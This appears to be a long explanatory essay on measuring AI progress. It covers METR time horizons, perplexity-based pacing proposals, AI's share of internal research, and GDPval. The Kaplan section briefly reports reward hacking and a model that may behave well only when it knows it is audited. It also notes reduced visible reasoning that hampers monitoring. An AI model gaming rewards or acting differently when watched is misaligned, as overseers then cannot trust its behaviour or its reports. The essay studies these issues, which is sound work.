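METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.

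Next, METR gives the AI model its tools and has it attempt each task several times, typically six or eight. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The time the AI takes doesn't count towards the result.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length:

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in item response theory, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the model's passes and failures. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length changes the bracket by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16.

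Suppose a model has $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is $\sigma(0.6 \times 2)$, or 77%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Human time | Doublings below the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 23% |

For 80% success, the part inside $\sigma$ has to equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. That requires a task 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, so the 80% horizon is about 48 minutes.

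Some tasks are variations on each other, and METR gives them less weight so that one large group doesn't dominate the result. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the size of its group, so 16 similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones.

### What the hours mean

A model's four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, though people often think it means the model can work unaided for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the model might finish a four-hour task in under an hour.

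The people METR times are also new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore about two hours' work for a freelancer or a new employee, and someone who already knows the code may need much less. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem.

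An AI system with a 50% success rate tends to pass some tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having even odds on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all fails. If task length determined the odds on every attempt, the figure would be about 60%. So running an agent again after it fails often won't help.

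The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. An employer who can't check the work carefully should pay more attention to the 80% horizon, and might want a 99% one. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

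### From a seven-month doubling to a ceiling

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A doubling time of $d$ months means growth by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ a year, or about 3.3 for seven months. Progress seemed to have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported the faster rate. METR also cautioned in its announcement of the paper that the models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote assistant.

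Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) expanded the set of tasks to try to keep it hard enough to measure newer models. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for recent models more precise. The new data supported the faster rate of growth in time horizons, about tenfold a year for models from 2024 on.

The extra room lasted a few weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the problem from inside METR. In January, when the best model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was already about 12 hours.

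The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress even at a rate of tenfold a year. The interval is especially wide at the top because the collection has no task longer than 30 hours, and so provides little evidence of where the model's success would drop off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the 1.1 collection "nearly saturated".

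In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. The model still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR ran only a few tests of its own when it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member.

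By August, the chart still had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR can't test every model and publishes only estimates it is willing to defend, so readers can't infer from a model's absence whether it was good.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measure again on November 20. The tenfold yearly growth in the Time Horizon 1.1 data means a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the original seven months. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the old rate and about 100 hours at the new one.

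*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update shows some abilities still growing exponentially. It gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months. Four months is close to the recent rate.

The update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. The open-ended tasks are arguably the more important addition. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction than to coding, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. A time horizon measured only on checkable tasks could therefore grow tenfold a year while models improved much more slowly at the rest of a researcher's job.

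METR tested this sort of judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are a useful corrective to the headline trend, but they come from a small number of tasks, and researchers at one organisation decided what counted as a useful evaluation. They are also hard to place on the chart, because METR calculates a horizon from how long each task takes a person and whether the AI passes or fails it, and it isn't obvious how long it takes a person to have a good research idea. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

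METR has also looked at research speed inside a company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Are these the right tasks?

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates. Version 1.1 has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours, so a few of them can change the result a lot. In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR left out the publicly available tasks, and Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, so the high scores were probably real.

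METR's published intervals account for this kind of luck, and often extend by a factor of two in each direction. They don't account for the possibility that the whole collection of tasks is unlike real work. The tasks are self-contained and have a clear definition of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

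Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this criticism with data from inside AI companies. Extending METR's trend gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google. Those figures are therefore about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

However, the 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, not from a METR measurement, and it is far beyond the range where METR considered its own estimates reliable. Companies' records may also include requests that nobody could have completed as written, while people have completed most of METR's tasks. I doubt these objections account for a hundredfold gap, and METR's results on messy tasks point in the same direction as Naam's. But Naam's comparison is a better argument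 against using the chart to predict what happens in an office than against using it to measure progress on well-defined software tasks.

The trend may hold more widely, since METR found similar exponential growth in other fields. But the horizons there were very different, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In some fields the measure barely works, because the length of task an AI can do means little if long tasks aren't much harder for it than short ones. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a task takes humans was a poor guide to AI success in understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

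### How reliable are the human times?

For 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, METR had no valid human completion time and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

Even measured times vary a lot. By METR's calculation, 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. These errors tend to inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose times are too high.

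METR estimated the size of the effect by adding more noise to the task times, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. On average, this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A cruder check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

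Another error works in the other direction. METR averages only the successful attempts, so someone who gives up after six hours doesn't raise the estimate of the task's length. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. That is about enough to offset METR's correction for noise, but the two calculations use different methods, so they may not cancel exactly.

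The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task took people half as long as METR thought, every horizon would halve, but each model's horizon would still be the same multiple of the previous model's. Only errors that differ between short and long tasks can change the trend. For example, if METR assigned its best programmers to the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and recent progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

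### How much depends on the curve?

For a model near the top of METR's range, a few mistakes on easy tasks can raise the 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even very capable models occasionally fail them. Because the curve gives these failures a very low probability, fitting it to them flattens the whole curve. The flatter curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length.

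METR demonstrated this by recalculating Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon rose, as it should with better results, almost doubling to over two hours.

METR had also mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes in its calculation, which flattened the curves. Removing the penalty in March 2026 reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

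The March note tried other reasonable curves, some with a different shape and some with no fixed shape. These curves reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The changes are large, but they mostly stayed within METR's very wide intervals. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

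### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

All of these curves leave open whether equal steps in human time are equally difficult for an AI. On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether they are equally hard by replacing METR's formula with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

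where $\alpha$ is the AI's ability and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's method assumes that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape, requiring only that longer tasks never become easier on average.

The result is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in METR's collection is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that improves slightly could move a long way up the chart if its horizon is in the flat part.

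Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs were outside METR's original 95% intervals.

This is more of a problem for drawing conclusions from a particular jump among those older models than for the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of ability ($\alpha$) without converting them into human time, and rescaled the results, the points almost matched METR's original chart. METR's method therefore seems to have tracked software ability quite well, even where its estimates in minutes were wrong.

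Nguyen and Fithian were more worried about extending the scale. Tasks of several days or weeks may not continue the straight line, because $f$ depends on which tasks the designers manage to build. If the longer tasks fall on another flat stretch, horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability, and on a steep stretch they could stall while models kept getting better. The two recommend publishing the difficulty curve alongside the horizons whenever designers add longer tasks to a collection, so that readers can tell these cases apart.

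## Measuring progress inside AI companies

Independent testers mostly work with models already on sale, while AI companies hold stronger ones they haven't released. In December 2026, Anthropic published scores for three such models. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model the company had released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, gives both scores.

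Outsiders also want to know how much AI contributes to building AI. If models speed up the research that produces their successors, progress could keep getting faster. Benchmark scores for finished models give little warning of this. The companies have the relevant records, so what the public can learn depends on what the companies choose to release.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does the same for the other tokens, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

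$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $L$ is the loss, which some companies call log-perplexity. With some invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 1/8 | 2.08 |
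| I really | like | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The average loss is 1.39, which gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 1.16 and a perplexity of 3.2.

This measure avoids several problems with benchmarks. Nobody has to write an answer key, because the text itself contains the right answers. And no model can predict ordinary text perfectly, so scores don't bunch up at 100%.

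But the result depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose a second model splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and gives "olate" a probability of almost 1 once it has seen "choc". If it predicts the whole sentence as well as the first model, its total loss is the same, but the average now covers four tokens instead of three. The average loss falls to 1.04 and the perplexity to 2.8, even though the predictions are no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, as long as everyone does it and uses the same text.

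### Pachocki's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining. Pachocki wants developers to limit how fast they advance by agreeing on thresholds based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each threshold until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

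OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. This means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70.

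Log-perplexity has fallen roughly seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the data and found a fall of about 0.022 a year until that month and about 0.156 a year after it. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and reaching 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate or nearly three years at the old one.

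Some of the change might come from the test. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of reactions to the proposal, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord also pointed out that newer models train on more code, which would help them predict OpenAI's code in particular. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that can't explain a break in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

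Pachocki names four difficulties with using perplexity as a limit, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise:

1. Different companies' figures are hard to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have similar scores on Anthropic's index (176.4 and 179.4), but OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for one and Anthropic reports 0.237 for the other. The difference reveals almost nothing about which model predicts text better.
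2. Perplexity is detached from the evaluations that developers act on. Nobody can read off from a loss of 0.70 whether a model could help someone build a weapon.
3. It ignores advances outside pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.
4. Nobody knows its floor. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, but it is unclear how much further it can fall or what a model at the floor could do.

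### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and a much better guide to ability than training compute. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, and the first is a much stronger version of Pachocki's third difficulty.

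| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

If companies had agreed on a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The three Claude models have almost the same loss, but the last scores over 10 points more than the first. Anthropic calculates the index itself, and it tests Claude in the best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in their public ones. That could bias comparisons between the companies, but it doesn't affect those within each company, which are the ones Kaplan needs.

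The second drawback is Goodhart's law. A company under a limit would want its loss to look high, and Kaplan points out that it could do this while giving up almost nothing. It could change how training winds down, add another training objective, or leave the test text in a slightly unfamiliar format, and the model might be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, but the company could get a worse score on a combined index only by selling a worse product or lying about its results.

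Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, give a more extreme example. A company could build a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that immediately, but would find it harder to judge a company that had switched to predicting several tokens at once, which might be a trick or just better engineering.

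Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic's automated audits give this view some support. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

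Four models are not much evidence, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test, so it may have behaved well only for the auditors. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models that do the monitoring would improve as well. Neither company has shown which of these effects is larger, so the third objection is much weaker than the first two.

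Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, and a combined index of trained models' abilities. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models.

### How much would a limit on perplexity slow AI?

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much the objection about reinforcement learning matters, at least for models that anyone can download. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusting for differences in tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its log-perplexity and release date.

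The release date captures improvements from everything except pretraining. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same era (interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most.

Ivanov is unsure it would hold. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would presumably put more money and people into everything else, which would make the remaining progress faster than 52%. But if open-weight developers train more for benchmarks, as Epoch AI suspects, that could raise scores at a fixed perplexity without an equal gain in general ability. Perplexity on code, web pages and other text gave much the same answer, at least for these models, which is some reassurance about Ord's worry.

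Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit, but prefer other ways of slowing AI. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher with more reinforcement learning. They also worry about what they call overhang, in which companies under a limit keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or the company broke it, so they would also restrict research on pretraining methods.

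They aren't very worried about the missing link to particular dangers or the unknown floor, which make it hard to decide when a limit should start, because they believe AI development should slow down now. These problems matter more to someone who wants to wait for evidence of a specific danger, because perplexity alone would not provide that evidence.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to describe the work of building models, whereas loss and index scores describe the models themselves. Its main result is that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

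IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic got these numbers. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people did the work in each category and what part AI played. A separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working alone). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

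Claude is therefore the subject of the measurement, the investigator and the judge. If Claude tends to exaggerate AI's part in a piece of work, a separate copy will probably have the same tendency. Using a newer version of Claude as the judge could also change the percentage even if the work stayed the same. The records may also overstate AI's share, since agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do, while researchers may make important decisions in conversations that nobody records. Anthropic could test for some of this by having staff rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

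Human ratings have their own problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

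The rise from under 1% to 26% may overstate how much the work changed, because the figure depends on a cut-off. Suppose Claude did 60% of a typical task in February and 80% in August, and the judge labels a task AI-led if Claude did more than 75% of it. The AI-led share would jump from almost nothing to most of the work, even though Claude's contribution grew by only a third.

The share also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller because people have to check its work. Anthropic's publication also covers how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

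Along with results, OpenAI has reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in September. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objects that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover. It would rise even if ten agents spent a night on a useless experiment.

The success rates OpenAI published in November are more informative. OpenAI looked at research tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, grouped them by the estimated time a person would need, and estimated how many the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

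| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates come from real work, but OpenAI estimates the human times instead of measuring them, as METR tries to do. The rates can also shift with the mix of tasks. They fall when researchers trust their agents more and give them harder jobs, and rise when researchers learn what agents are good at and pick suitable jobs. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, so progress may have been somewhat faster than the table suggests.

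A curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month, would reach 50% success at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These estimates are very rough because each curve rests on only two points. But METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, so a company's everyday research seems to be much harder for agents than METR's tidy tasks of the same length.

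Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI had announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. A month later, its agents were failing about two thirds of the tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Both can be true because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

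### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct way to find out whether AI is speeding up AI development is to measure how fast models are improving and then work out why. METR tried to do this at Anthropic in its assessment of October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked there from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

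METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

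When METR included every developer's models, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Or perhaps Anthropic trains less for benchmarks than its competitors do. The second explanation is more flattering to Anthropic, and the index can't show which is correct.

It is even harder to say how much of the acceleration AI caused, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were changing at the same time and there was no identical company working without AI to compare it with. METR guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%, and said that other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI.

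Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster, which is plausible, since competitors want details of how a company trains its models. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It said much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

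The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said in a financial filing that the company "may imminently meet" it.

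Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR read. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

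## From test scores to results with real users and real work

OpenAI's researchers know AI agents better than almost anyone, and their agents still failed most of the longer jobs. Most users know less about the tools and can't rearrange their work around them as easily. Benchmarks don't measure these difficulties because their designers choose the task, write the request and mark the answer.

### Between the score and the result

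Outside a test, users do all of that themselves, and they may not bring the tasks a model is good at. A law firm gets little from a model's skill at contract law if its staff mainly use the model to tidy up emails.

Users also tend to explain less than test designers do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this by cutting the instructions in OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

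Some benchmarks have a second language model play the user, which is cheaper than recruiting people but not very realistic. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulated shoppers were more polite and asked more questions than the real ones. Agents did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with those of standard American English.

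The user then has to notice when an answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the user catches 5 of the 10 mistakes but also rejects 5 right answers. The user then relies on 85 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and has to redo the other 10. More careful checking would catch more mistakes, but it could easily take more time than the AI saved.

Finally, an organisation has to do something useful with the output. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and its false alarms overwhelmed doctors. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in testing were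 ones doctors had already spotted.

Researchers have mostly studied the model and neglected these later steps. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and Kim, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents from 2023 to 2025. Of these papers, 83% measured technical performance, while only 30% included human-centred measures and 30% economic ones. Only 15% combined technical and human-centred measures. The review counted what papers measured, so it doesn't show how large the gap between scores and outcomes is.

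### GDPval

One way to narrow the gap is to test models on work that people already get paid for. GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task went through at least three human reviews. In a typical task, the model gets a request and some reference files, and has to produce a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file.

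Most published results come from a subset of 220 tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. The blinding is imperfect, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes identified itself. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties.

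Claude Opus 4.1 had the best GDPval score in the 2025 paper, at 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes story.

A score of 85% doesn't mean that a company could hand over 85% of its work, because somebody has to find out which results are good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time needed if an expert tries the model once, checks the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough:

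$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the time the model takes, $R$ is the time the expert spends checking, $H$ is the time the expert would need without AI, and $w$ is the model's win rate. On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. The first two rows below follow the paper's figures. The last two assume GPT-5's speed and the same checking time.

| Model | Win rate | Expected time | Speed-up |
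|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| Hypothetical model | 84.9% | 175 minutes | 2.3 times |
| Hypothetical perfect model | 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts did, but using it this way saved them only about 11% of their time. GPT-4o would have slowed them down. Even a perfect model would make them only 3.6 times as fast if they still spent nearly two hours checking each piece of work.

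In some ways, the calculation understates the savings from using AI. It assumes the expert starts over whenever the model loses, but when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". It also leaves out the time managers already spend checking people's work. However, it doesn't count the harm from serious mistakes. The reviewers rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud, and one of those could cancel the savings from many good results.

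### The Remote Labor Index

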